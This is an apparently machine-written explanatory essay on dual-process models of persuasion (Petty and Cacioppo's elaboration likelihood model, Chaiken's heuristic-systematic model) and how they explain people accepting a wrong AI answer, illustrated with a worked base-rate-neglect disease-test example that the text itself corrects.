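# Dual-process models of persuasion and the acceptance of wrong AI answers

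## A wrong AI answer that comes with reasons

Dual-process models of persuasion are theories in social psychology about how a message changes someone's mind. They hold that people sometimes think through a message's arguments and sometimes rely on something easier, such as who is speaking or how confident the speaker sounds. Psychologists developed these theories around 1980 to explain how people respond to other people. The theories are now also useful for studying how people respond to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these programs usually give reasons for their answers, and the reasons are just as fluent when the answer is wrong. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may have weighed the reasons and found them convincing, or may barely have read them.

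### The disease test

Suppose a disease affects 1% of people. A test detects 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 9% of the people who do not. Someone tests positive and asks an AI how likely it is that they have the disease. The AI answers 90% and gives its reasons in three steps:

1. The test detects 90% of cases, so it is good at finding the disease when the disease is there.
2. The test wrongly flags only 9% of healthy people, so a healthy person will seldom get a positive result.
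3. A positive result therefore almost always comes from a real case, and the chance of disease equals the test's detection rate, 90%.

The right answer is about 9%. Take 1,000 people. Ten have the disease, and nine of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, about 89 test positive too. That makes 98 positive results, of which nine are real. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same figure. The share of people who are sick and test positive is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, the share who are healthy and test positive is 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0891, and 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891) comes to about 0.092. (The test's false-alarm rate is also 9%. That is a coincidence.)

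The AI uses the correct detection and false-alarm rates, and it is right that any one healthy person will seldom test positive. Its mistake is the conclusion it draws after "therefore". Healthy people outnumber sick people by 99 to 1, so even a small fraction of them produces far more positive results than the sick do. The AI never takes into account that only 1% of people are sick, so it confuses the share of sick people who test positive with the share of people who test positive who are sick. Psychologists call this error base rate neglect.

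Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, use the same three percentages for mammograms and breast cancer. Doctors have made this kind of mistake too. In *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*, Gigerenzer reports that when he and Ulrich Hoffrage gave German doctors a problem of this type, their estimates ranged from 1% to 90%, and 90% was the most common. He also describes an earlier, more informal study in which about 95 of 100 American physicians put the chance near 75% when it was 7.7%.

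An AI today probably wouldn't make this mistake on this exact problem, if only because the problem is so famous. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken, were close to optimal on another exercise in Bayes' rule. The models had to judge which of two hospital workers was the doctor, before and after learning that one of them had performed surgery. That update is easy because the models almost always put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at zero, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases. The disease test stands in for those harder cases, where the flaw is just as hard to notice in the text and nobody can check it with a calculator.

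### Four readers who accept it

Ruth has used the AI for months, and it has worked well for her. She sees "90%" and stops reading. If the answer had been 40%, she would have accepted that too.

Leo has no particular opinion of the AI. He notices that its answer is long and orderly, with numbered steps and no hesitation, and he assumes it must come from something that has worked the problem out. If asked a minute later, he could not say what the steps were.

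Priya checks whether each step follows from the one before, as she would with a textbook or a stranger's letter. She confirms that the detection rate is correct and the false-alarm rate is low, but she misses the flaw because the conclusion seems to follow.

Tomas reads as carefully as Priya, and at the conclusion he wonders what happened to the 1%. But he trusts the AI, so he assumes the 90% already accounts for it and reads on. If he had read the same three steps in an anonymous forum post, he would have pursued the question and perhaps found the error.

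All four end up believing the answer is 90%, so a record of who accepted it would not distinguish them. But they need different kinds of help. A warning that the AI makes mistakes might stop Ruth from accepting the answer, and might turn Tomas's passing doubt into serious doubt. Cutting the answer to one plain sentence removes most of what impressed Leo. Neither helps Priya much, because she needs to understand base rates, or at least to see the problem in a form that makes them hard to miss.

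Many people are like Priya in lacking a piece of understanding. Before any training, about a third of the 577 medical students whom Feufel and colleagues tested solved a problem of this kind when it used percentages, while 68% solved one that used counts of people, like the 1,000 above. An hour of training raised these figures to 64% and 89%. The two problems had different subjects (poisonous mushrooms for the percentages, members of a choir for the counts), so the format may not account for the whole gap. This doesn't affect the gain from training, because each student answered the same two questions before and after.

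### Reasons for an answer, and how the model got there

In research on AI, "explanation" can mean either an account of how a model arrived at its answer or a case for why the answer is correct. An *AI explanation*, or rationale, is text of the second kind, in which an AI gives reasons why its answer is correct, whether or not those reasons produced the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) define the term this way in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* and do not assume that the text faithfully describes how the model arrived at its answer.

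Much of explainable AI tries to describe the process inside the model rather than give reasons to believe its answer. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), for example, participants answered multiple-choice logic questions with an AI's help, and some of them saw highlights on the five phrases to which the AI had internally given the most weight. These highlights are evidence about the model, but they contain no argument that the suggested option is right.

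In the disease test, the AI might have reached 90% by repeating a common error from its training text and written the three steps afterwards, or it might have reasoned through them. Either way, Priya sees the same bad steps. Whether an explanation persuades is a separate question from whether it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

An AI can also give a correct answer for a bad reason. Suppose the AI had said 9%, on the ground that the test is wrong about healthy people 9% of the time. The number is right, but the reason doesn't support it, and a reader who accepts that reasoning has learned something false about tests. Most experiments score only the answer, but Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that some researchers have begun to extend their measures to such cases.

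### Overreliance and discernment

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, as Ruth, Leo, Priya and Tomas all do. It is a behavior, so it differs from trust, which is an attitude. Someone can distrust an AI and still follow it because they have nothing better to go on.

The definition ignores what the reader believed beforehand, which is a little worrying because someone who already thought 90% would "accept" the AI's answer without being influenced by it. Combining the reader's first judgement with the AI's answer gives four situations.

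| | The AI answers 9% (right) | The AI answers 90% (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader first thought 9% (right)** | They agree from the start; acceptance reveals little about the AI's influence | Switching to 90% is overreliance; keeping 9% is correct self-reliance |
| **Reader first thought 90% (wrong)** | Switching to 9% is correct reliance on the AI; keeping 90% is under-reliance | They agree from the start, on a mistake; acceptance is overreliance, though the AI may not have caused it |

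In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) follow an earlier scheme that defines "over-reliance" more narrowly, as starting out right and switching to the AI's wrong answer. They reasonably exclude cases where the reader and the AI agree from the start, because reliance can't then be distinguished from coincidence. Such agreement may still affect how readers judge the AI's reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning, so a reader may accept bad reasons for an answer they already believed.

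Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the broad definition, ten used the tight one, and two used a third scheme. The "overreliance rates" from two experiments may therefore measure different things.

The tight definition requires everyone to answer before seeing the advice, as people did in 20 of the 22 experiments. Ruth never formed an estimate of her own, so the definition doesn't cover her. Worse, answering first changes the behaviour under study. He and colleagues recount that an earlier team tried to reduce overreliance by having people make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. Experiments with that step may well understate how often people accept wrong answers when they simply ask and read.

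A reader may also move only part of the way towards the AI's answer, for example from 50% to 80% after seeing the AI's 90%. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, both of this reader's answers count as errors, and the score does not show the AI's influence. For such cases researchers use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. This reader moved 30 of the 40 points between their first answer and the AI's, a weight of 0.75.

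Overreliance alone doesn't measure how well a reader judges AI answers, because someone who rejects every answer shows no overreliance without exercising any judgement. *Discernment* measures this as the difference between how often a reader accepts correct AI answers and how often they accept wrong ones. A reader who accepts 70% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones has a discernment of 30 percentage points. A reader who accepts everything, or nothing, has a discernment of zero.

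This matters because other scores can improve while discernment stays the same. Suppose an AI is right 80 times in 100, and a reader has the acceptance rates just given. The reader accepts 56 right answers and rejects 12 wrong ones, making 68 good decisions. If explanations then raise both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, the reader accepts 64 right answers and rejects 10 wrong ones, making 74 good decisions. Performance and overreliance have both increased, but the reader is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Anything that raises acceptance of right and wrong answers equally will produce this pattern, provided the AI is right more than half the time.

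An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Adding natural-language explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The effect of explanations on whether participants followed the advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain in discernment. Still, anyone who saw only the share of appropriate decisions would have concluded that explanations help people judge the advice.

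### From automation bias to persuasion

Concern about people following machines long predates chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow the system without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the system anyway.

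Ruth fits the weak form because the 1% figure was in the question and she never looked at it. Tomas is closer to the strong form. Priya fits neither well, because she consulted the evidence without giving the AI special deference, and then a bad argument convinced her.

The older research had little need for a category like hers, because a cockpit alarm gives the pilot no reasons to find convincing or unconvincing. Language models do give reasons. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that their advice, unlike conventional automated advice, comes with fluent explanations that add to its credibility. Readers could also inspect these explanations for errors, but a review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2026), concludes that explanations often fail to improve users' accuracy or reduce automation bias, though they may make a system more acceptable to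 its users.

AI advice that comes with reasons is a persuasive message, and even in an experiment it is hard to isolate which part of the message persuades the reader. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), researchers had a language model write explanations at several levels of persuasiveness. They concede that the most extreme version contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so more than persuasiveness had changed. If a reader accepted the advice in that version, it would be unclear whether the argument or the way it was worded had persuaded them.

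Social psychology has two main dual-process models of persuasion. In the elaboration likelihood model, people change their attitudes either by thinking about the arguments (the central route) or by responding to cues such as the speaker's reputation, with little thought about the arguments (the peripheral route). In the heuristic-systematic model, readers can examine a message's content, apply simple learned rules such as "experts are right", or do both at once.

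## The elaboration likelihood model

By the 1970s psychologists had studied persuasion for decades but still disagreed about what their results meant. An expert source sometimes made a message more persuasive, sometimes made no difference and sometimes backfired. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model to explain these results. They proposed that a source's expertise matters a lot to people who aren't thinking about the arguments and much less to people who are. Two experiments on the same kind of source could get different results just because one audience was thinking harder than the other.

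*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) sets out the model in seven postulates. The model concerns attitudes, which Petty and Cacioppo define as general evaluations of people, objects and issues, such as the view that a tax reform is a good idea. They assume that people want to hold correct attitudes, but add that no attitude is correct in an absolute sense and that people judge correctness by their own standards. By contrast, the chance of having a disease after a positive test has a right answer regardless of anyone's standards.

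### From message to attitude

*Elaboration* is the amount of thought a reader gives to the arguments in a message. A reader who elaborates on an argument goes beyond understanding or remembering it, comparing it with what they already know about the subject and forming their own thoughts about it.

People differ widely in how much they think about the arguments in a message. Petty and Cacioppo imagine the US Treasury Secretary arguing for a tax reform. One person goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and recalculates their own taxes under the new system. Another supports the plan because the Secretary seems credible. Most people fall somewhere between these two, on a continuum from no thought about the arguments to careful thought about every one. The central route describes what typically happens towards the careful end, and the peripheral route what typically happens towards the other.

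Elaboration is also different from effort. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and relates each question to what he knows. The other hasn't, so he reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer and that he has already marked "c" twice. The second student may be thinking hard, but about exams in general rather than the subject. Similarly, someone could spend ten minutes working out whether an AI is trustworthy and still be on the peripheral route, because they haven't thought about the AI's arguments.

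In the model, a message changes an attitude in these steps:

1. The reader has to want to think about the arguments. Personal relevance increases this motivation, as does responsibility for the decision. Some people also have more of it in general, which psychologists measure as need for cognition.
2. The reader has to be able to think about them. Distraction, a confusing text or a lack of knowledge about the subject can prevent this.
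3. If both conditions hold, the reader has thoughts about the arguments, and these may be mostly favourable, mostly unfavourable or neither.
4. If favourable thoughts predominate and the reader stores them in memory, the attitude moves towards the message. If unfavourable thoughts predominate, it moves away. Both are attitude change by the central route.
5. If the process fails at any of these points, a cue may still change the attitude by the peripheral route. Without a cue, the reader keeps the attitude they had.

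A motivated reader can therefore end up on the peripheral route. Someone who badly wants to get a medical decision right but can't follow the statistics may have nothing to go on except who is speaking.

Motivation and ability also determine how much cues matter compared with arguments. As people think more about the arguments, the arguments influence the outcome more and the cues influence it less. This claim is about relative influence, so it allows good arguments to have some effect on careless readers and a credible source to have some effect on careful ones, as O'Keefe (1995) points out in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*.

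### The comprehensive exam experiment

To test this trade-off, researchers have to vary the arguments and a cue in the same experiment and measure how each one's influence changes with motivation. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) did this with 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The students listened over headphones to a proposal to make seniors pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating. The researchers pretended to want the recordings rated for broadcast quality, and asked for the students' own opinions as if these were a side issue.

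They varied three things:

- **Personal relevance.** Half the students read that the university's chancellor was seeking policy changes for the following year, so the exam could affect them. The other half read that the changes would come in ten years.
- **Source.** The proposal supposedly came either from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, or from a class at a local high school. The same man read every version.
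- **Arguments.** The recording contained eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. The strong version used statistics, for example that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied more on opinions and anecdotes. In one, a friend of the author's had taken a comprehensive exam and now had a prestigious academic position.

The number of arguments stayed the same because it can itself be a cue. Someone can be impressed that there are six arguments without thinking about any of them. A similar experiment that Shelly Chaiken had published the year before did vary the number, giving people either two arguments or six.

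The table gives each group's average attitude on a standardized scale, where higher means more favourable to the exam. Eighteen other students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

| | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, high-school class | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, high-school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exam next year** | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
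| **Exam in ten years** | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam could affect the students, it hardly mattered who had proposed it. On average across the groups, strong arguments scored about 1.1 points higher than weak ones, while the expert source scored only 0.1 higher than the high-school class. When the exam was ten years away, the difference between strong and weak arguments shrank to about 0.3, and the difference between the sources grew to 0.7.

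These changes are the experiment's two interactions, in which the effect of one factor depended on the level of another. The interaction between relevance and argument quality was fairly clear (p < .02). The one between relevance and source expertise only just reached the usual significance threshold (p < .05), and with about 18 students in each group, it could easily have missed it.

The source manipulation was also rather weak. On an 11-point scale, students rated the expert source's qualifications at 6.8 and the high-school class's at 5.7. The arguments had a much bigger effect on the same rating, which was 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. Students evidently judged the source partly by its arguments. An AI that gives convincing reasons may gain credibility in the same way, which would make it hard to separate the influence of the source from that of the arguments.

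The researchers did not record what the students were thinking while they listened, so they had to infer the route from the pattern of attitudes. When asked which arguments they remembered, students recalled more of the strong ones than of the weak ones (4.2 against 3.2), but personal relevance did not affect how many they recalled, and those who recalled more were no more likely to agree. Memory for the arguments is therefore a poor sign of how much thought someone gave them.

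### The razor advertisement

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, used the same design with 160 students and a magazine advertisement for an invented disposable razor. Some students expected to choose a razor as a free gift afterwards and read that the new brand would soon be on sale in their area. The others expected to choose a toothpaste. In the strong version, the razor gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. In the weak version, it floated in water "with a minimum of rust". The endorsers were either well-known athletes or ordinary people from Bakersfield, California.

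On a scale from −4 to 4, strong arguments raised the razor's rating by about 3.1 points among students who expected to choose a razor, and by about 0.9 points among those who expected to choose toothpaste. The athletes raised the rating by about 1.1 points in the toothpaste group but did not raise it in the razor group. Both interactions were statistically significant, with p < .0001 for argument quality.

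The effect of 0.9 in the toothpaste group was also significant, so even these students must have taken in some of the arguments. This fits a continuum better than a choice between two separate routes. The researchers also asked the students to list their thoughts about the razor, but only after they had looked at twelve advertisements. The students listed barely more than one thought each, and none of the manipulations affected the number. As in the exam experiment, the evidence that some students had thought more than others comes from their attitudes.

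### One variable, several roles

In an earlier experiment with a shampoo advertisement, Petty and Cacioppo expected attractive endorsers to influence mainly students who had no stake in the product. But the endorsers' looks mattered just as much to students who did. Petty and his colleagues later suggested that the endorsers' hair had served as evidence that the shampoo worked. Attractive hair would then be an argument for students thinking of buying the shampoo, whereas students with no interest in it would respond to an attractive face as a cue.

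One of the model's postulates generalizes this idea. A variable can affect persuasion by serving as an argument, by serving as a cue, or by changing the amount or direction of people's thinking about the arguments, so no variable is inherently a cue. Rhetorical questions, for instance, are not arguments, but Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker found that they made uninvolved listeners think more about a message and disrupted the thinking of involved ones.

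Careful readers are not always impartial, so the direction of their thoughts matters. Petty and Cacioppo call processing relatively objective when someone is trying to find the truth. A couple choosing their first mortgage want the best loan and don't mind which bank offers it. Parents deciding whether their child is a delinquent may think just as hard, but one answer threatens them, so they are likely to come up with more thoughts in favour of the other. This is *biased processing*, and it still belongs to the central route because it takes effort. Trust in a source can bias a reader's thoughts in the same way. Petty and Cacioppo expect purely objective or purely biased processing to be rare, since people usually have mixed motives and know more about one side of an issue than the other.

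The postulate makes the model realistic but also harder to refute. Researchers who are free to choose the role afterwards can call attractiveness a cue if attractive endorsers influence only uninvolved people, and an argument for some people if they influence everyone, so either result fits the model. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a reference article, lists this flexibility among the standard criticisms. Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the role in advance. In the razor experiment, Petty and colleagues first checked that most people considered an endorser's fame irrelevant to the merits of a razor, so the athletes could only reasonably count as a cue. Anyone who wants to call an AI's fluency or reputation a cue has to show something similar about its readers.

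### Why attitudes formed by thought should last

In the model's last postulate, Petty and Cacioppo claim that attitudes formed mostly by thinking about arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and resist opposing messages better than attitudes formed mostly from cues.

They give two explanations. The first is that someone who evaluates several arguments has to go back to what they already know about the subject each time, which strengthens the connections between the attitude and the reasons for it. Both then come to mind more easily, and the reasons are available when somebody challenges the attitude. A cue, by contrast, may require only a single judgement, such as that the speaker is an expert. The second explanation is that people who remember having thought carefully may feel more confident in their conclusion, and so be slower to give it up.

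The comparison assumes that both people received the same message and changed their minds by the same amount. Cues can produce lasting attitudes too, but Petty and Cacioppo expect this to take more repetition, as in advertising.

The razor experiment provides a little evidence on behaviour. Students' attitudes to the razor correlated more strongly with their intention to buy it in the involved group (0.59) than in the other (0.36), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the experiment measured intentions rather than purchases.

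Some evidence on persistence comes from the sleeper effect, in which people who have a reason to discount a message, such as an untrustworthy source, are sometimes persuaded more later than at first. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, a meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín, found that this delayed increase was larger when people had more ability or motivation to think about the message. This is roughly what the postulate predicts, if thinking about the arguments has a lasting effect while the reason for discounting them fades. The finding is also a little worrying for warnings about AI, because a reader who has thought through a persuasive wrong answer, and rejects it only because AI makes mistakes, might come to believe it later.

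### What makes an argument strong

All these experiments need strong and weak arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo find by pretesting. They collect candidate arguments, ask people to think about them, and record their thoughts. An argument is strong if the thoughts are mostly favourable and weak if they are mostly unfavourable. *Argument quality* in this model therefore means how favourable people's thoughts are when they think about an argument, not whether the argument is logically valid.

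O'Keefe objects that this makes part of the theory circular. When an experimenter finds that strong arguments persuade careful listeners better than weak ones, the result is almost guaranteed, because the experimenter chose the strong arguments for how well careful listeners respond to them. In an earlier book, O'Keefe compared this to the discovery that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried." If the result doesn't appear, the experimenter can keep the theory by concluding that the arguments weren't really strong or weak, or that the listeners weren't really thinking.

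The objection holds for that one result, but it doesn't invalidate the experiments. No pretest guarantees that students will think harder about an exam next year than about one in ten years, or that an expert source will lose its influence when they do, so either prediction could have failed. However, the experiments can't establish whether careful readers prefer arguments that are actually good, which is the question that matters most for wrong AI answers.

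*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) tests whether the strong arguments are better by an independent standard, using Petty and Cacioppo's original nine strong and nine weak arguments for the comprehensive exam. Two judges assessed each argument using critical questions from argumentation theory, such as whether the claimed effect could have another explanation. The strong arguments did better, passing on 90% of the answers and failing on 3%, with the rest neutral. The weak ones still passed on 71% and failed on 25%.

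The judges answered questions about whether the exam would have the effect each argument claimed and whether that effect was desirable. The weak arguments did worse on both. One weak argument was that the exam would increase students' anxiety, which is a poor reason to want the exam even if it is true.

This distinction goes back to *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (Areni and Lutz, 1988), which calls the first component argument strength and the second argument valence. When Areni and Lutz asked people to rate Petty and Cacioppo's arguments, the ratings differed in desirability but not in probability. Participants could tell that more anxiety is worse than higher grades, but didn't notice that some of the claims had poorer evidence.

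The 2002 researchers then tested this directly on 60 students at the University of Nijmegen. Everyone read about the same three desirable effects of a new oral exam, but half the students read versions with a planted flaw in the evidence for each one:

- Grades had risen at a university with the exam, but the same university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in that period.
- The exam had improved teaching, according to a teacher at a university that used it. In the sound version, the source was the Ministry of Education.
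- Graduates earned higher starting salaries, as shown by one hotel and catering school, which wasn't a university. In the sound version, the examples were two universities.

The flaws had no measurable effect on attitudes, even among students who expected to take the exam themselves. With 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The thoughts the students wrote down are more informative, because only two of the 302 favourable or unfavourable thoughts mentioned any of the flaws. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied strength and valence separately in a follow-up, *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, and found that arguments with strong valence made a text more persuasive.

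*A Normative And Empirical Approach* presents the Nijmegen result as a contradiction of Petty and Cacioppo's claim about argument quality. But by Petty and Cacioppo's definition, an argument whose flaws nobody notices isn't weak, so the result doesn't contradict their model. It does show how far argument quality, as they define it, can differ from the quality of the evidence. Motivated readers may reliably reject an argument that offers nothing they want, but still miss a gap between evidence and conclusion. A wrong AI answer is more likely to contain the second kind of flaw.

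Petty and Cacioppo admitted that they had "ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious". One defense is that what counts as an argument depends on the person. In their example of a cigarette advertisement, older smokers may care most about tar content, while teenagers who smoke to impress their friends may find the rugged horseback riders in the picture more relevant. Both groups are thinking about what matters to them in a cigarette. Snyder and DeBono found a similar pattern. People who cared a lot about their social image would pay more for products whose advertisements offered an image, while those who cared less would pay more for products whose advertisements described the product. A fixed list of the features that make an argument good would therefore misclassify one group or the other.

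The other defence is that the experiments use strong and weak arguments only to test whether listeners are thinking about them. If listeners respond differently to the two, they must have been, and the test doesn't depend on why one set works better. Areni complains in *The effects of structural and grammatical variables on persuasion* that researchers have treated argument quality as an "expedient methodological tool", but it works for this purpose.

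Both defences are reasonable for the topics Petty and Cacioppo studied, but they don't help with a calculation. People can legitimately want different things from a cigarette or an exam, whereas a reader convinced by the argument for 90% has made a mistake.

In the disease test, Ruth has no motivation to think about the steps and relies on a source cue, the AI's good record. Leo relies on a style cue, since the length and order of the answer impress him much as six arguments might impress someone who hasn't considered any of them. Priya takes the central route. The AI's three steps evoke mostly favourable thoughts in her, so for her they are strong arguments in Petty and Cacioppo's sense, although a statistician would find them weak. She doesn't fit the ability condition neatly. Readers who know they can't assess an argument can fall back on cues, but Priya doesn't know she is missing anything.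 Tomas also takes the central route, but his trust in the AI biases his thoughts in its favour. If attitudes formed by thought do last longer, and if this extends to factual beliefs, then Priya's careful reading will lead her to hold on to her mistaken 90% for longer than Ruth and defend it better.

### Stiff's objection and later tests

In his dissertation, *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues* (Stiff, 1985), which became a journal article the following year, James Stiff argued that the model forces people to choose between processing arguments and processing cues without showing that they have to. He asked why someone who cares about an issue couldn't make more effort and consider both the arguments and the source, and why someone who mainly wants to save effort would bother with cues at all. He added that the exam experiment provides no data showing that uninvolved students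 processed more information about the source.

Stiff preferred a model of attention by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which mental capacity is elastic and people can devote more of it to a more demanding task. Someone moderately involved might then pay more attention to both the arguments and the source than someone uninvolved. Only at high involvement would attention to the arguments reduce attention to the source.

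The two theories therefore disagree about people with little involvement. On a simple reading of the trade-off, the source should matter most to them, whereas Stiff expected it to matter most to people with moderate involvement. He tested this by combining the results of earlier experiments. The effect of supporting evidence rose steadily with involvement, as expected under both theories. The effect of source credibility rose at first and then fell, as he had predicted. He had also expected knowledge to change the effect of evidence in a similar way to involvement, but it made no difference.

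The exam and razor experiments each had only two levels of involvement, so neither can distinguish a steady decline from a rise followed by a decline. Stiff's curve has a different weakness, because it comes from comparing experiments that may have differed in much besides involvement.

Petty and Cacioppo replied in 1987, together with Kasmer and Haugtvedt, and Stiff answered with Franklin Boster the same year. Part of the dispute is about what the model implies. Stiff was criticizing the 1981 version. In the 1986 version, the routes are explicitly the ends of a continuum, and arguments and cues can both influence people in between. That version can also explain a hump, because a source may affect how much people think. If a credible source leads moderately involved people to read more closely, and the arguments are good, then credibility will have its largest effect at moderate involvement.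 This explanation is coherent, but it relies on the same flexibility that makes the model hard to refute. It would be more convincing if experimenters predicted the hump in advance and showed that moderately involved people had read more closely.

The evidence is better on arguments. According to Simply Psychology, Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's central prediction, that argument quality matters more when people think more. The exam and razor results are therefore unlikely to be flukes. The meta-analysis doesn't resolve Stiff's question about sources, and pooling more experiments can't remove the circularity in how researchers choose their arguments. It also doesn't establish that the two routes are different processes, which Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) deny.

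## The heuristic-systematic model and the single-route objection

Shelly Chaiken developed the heuristic-systematic model independently of Petty and Cacioppo and at about the same time. As a graduate student in the 1970s, she came across an experiment in which women rated the attractiveness of three men from photographs. Some of the women received false feedback suggesting that their bodies had reacted strongly to one of the men. Women who didn't expect to meet any of the men relied on this feedback. Those who expected to meet one in a few weeks ignored it and seemed to examine the photographs longer and more critically. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) recount in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* that Chaiken thought persuasion might work similarly, with people using a simple rule when little depended on their answer and thinking harder when a lot did.

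In the heuristic-systematic model, systematic processing means trying to understand the available information through careful attention and reasoning. Heuristic processing means applying a simple rule to something easy to notice, such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments.

### Rules that readers have to learn

In this model, a *heuristic* is an if-then rule that people learn from experience. Experts tend to be right, so people learn to infer that a statement is probably correct if an expert made it. Other examples are "consensus implies correctness" and "argument length equals argument strength". Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest how people might learn the rule about length. If the convincing messages someone has encountered were usually longer and more detailed than the unconvincing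 ones, that person may come to treat length as a sign of strength. They cite a finding by Petty and Cacioppo that people who seemed to be relying on such rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three.

Because heuristics are a kind of stored knowledge, a cue has no power of its own. It sways a reader only under three conditions:

- The reader has learned a rule that connects the cue to a conclusion.
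- The rule comes to mind, perhaps because something has recently reminded the reader of it.
- The reader considers the rule a reliable guide in this case.

Leo, who accepted the 90% answer in the disease test because it was long and orderly, meets all three. He has learned that people who set out their steps have usually worked the problem out, and the numbered list brings this to mind. It doesn't occur to him that the rule may not hold for a language model, which can produce three steps as easily as one. Someone who doubted the rule could read the same list and not be persuaded by it. Before researchers call a feature of an AI's answer a cue, they therefore have to find out which rules readers hold, including any specific to machines. Asking people why they agreed may not be enough, since they can apply a heuristic without noticing.

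### How much confidence is enough

Chaiken assumes that people prefer less effort to more, all else equal. Her *sufficiency principle* explains why they sometimes think hard anyway. Readers keep thinking, if they are able to, until their confidence in their judgement reaches the level they want, which is called the *sufficiency threshold*. They try heuristics first because these take less effort, and turn to systematic processing if heuristics don't make them confident enough.

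Suppose someone asks an AI whether a houseplant is poisonous to cats, and wants to be 80% confident before buying it. The AI answers that the plant is harmless. After a glance at the answer she is 60% confident, so she reads the reasons. If she had relied on this AI for months, her trust in it might have lifted her straight to 85%, and she would have stopped there. If the cat had already eaten a leaf, she might want 95%, and the trusted AI would still leave her ten points short. (The percentages are only illustrative. All the principle requires is that people can be more or less confident.)

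A warning that the AI makes mistakes can therefore make a reader think more about an answer by lowering their actual confidence, and higher stakes can do so by raising the confidence they want. Neither helps much if the reader lacks the time or knowledge to examine the reasons.

Confidence here is the reader's own feeling of being sure, which can be mistaken. Priya reads all three steps of the disease test, finds each convincing, and stops because she feels sure. A persuasive explanation closes the confidence gap just as well for a wrong answer as for a right one.

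Maheswaran and Chaiken tested the sufficiency principle in 1991 with a 450-word description and a cue about what other people thought. People with an important task examined the description closely whether or not it matched the cue. People with an unimportant task examined it closely only when the two conflicted. The principle predicts this result, because a cue can give a casual reader enough confidence until something contradicts it. The result also suggests that a casual reader who trusts an AI will start thinking if its reasons are obviously bad, but will have no reason to if only careful reading reveals the flaw.

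### Chaiken's first experiments

In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) had students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised undergraduates or insulted them. The administrator then gave either two or six arguments for a proposal, such as switching to a trimester system. Some students expected to discuss this proposal at a later session, and others expected to discuss a different proposal.

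Among students who expected to discuss the proposal, six arguments changed opinions by about 1.7 points more on a 15-point scale than two arguments did, and the administrator's likability made no reliable difference. Among the other students, the likable administrator changed opinions by about 1.4 points more than the unlikable one, and the number of arguments made no reliable difference. Ten days later, the opinion change produced by the likable administrator among these other students had shrunk from 2.6 points to 1.7, while the opinions of students who had expected a discussion had stayed roughly stable.

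Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe these results as consistent with the hypotheses, and the pattern does match. But the hypothesis was that involvement changes how much arguments and likability matter, and neither interaction that would establish this was close to significant (p = .24 and .25). An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if it is about the same size in both.

In the second experiment, 80 students read either one argument from a likable speaker or five from an unlikable one. Which combination was more persuasive depended significantly on when the proposed change would happen. When it was years away, the likable speaker with one argument was more persuasive (4.7 points against 2.2). When it was soon, the unlikable speaker with five arguments was slightly more persuasive (3.7 against 2.8), though this difference could easily be due to chance. Since likability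 and the number of arguments changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Both experiments have the further problem that Chaiken varied the number of arguments, which can itself act as a cue.

### The answering machine experiment

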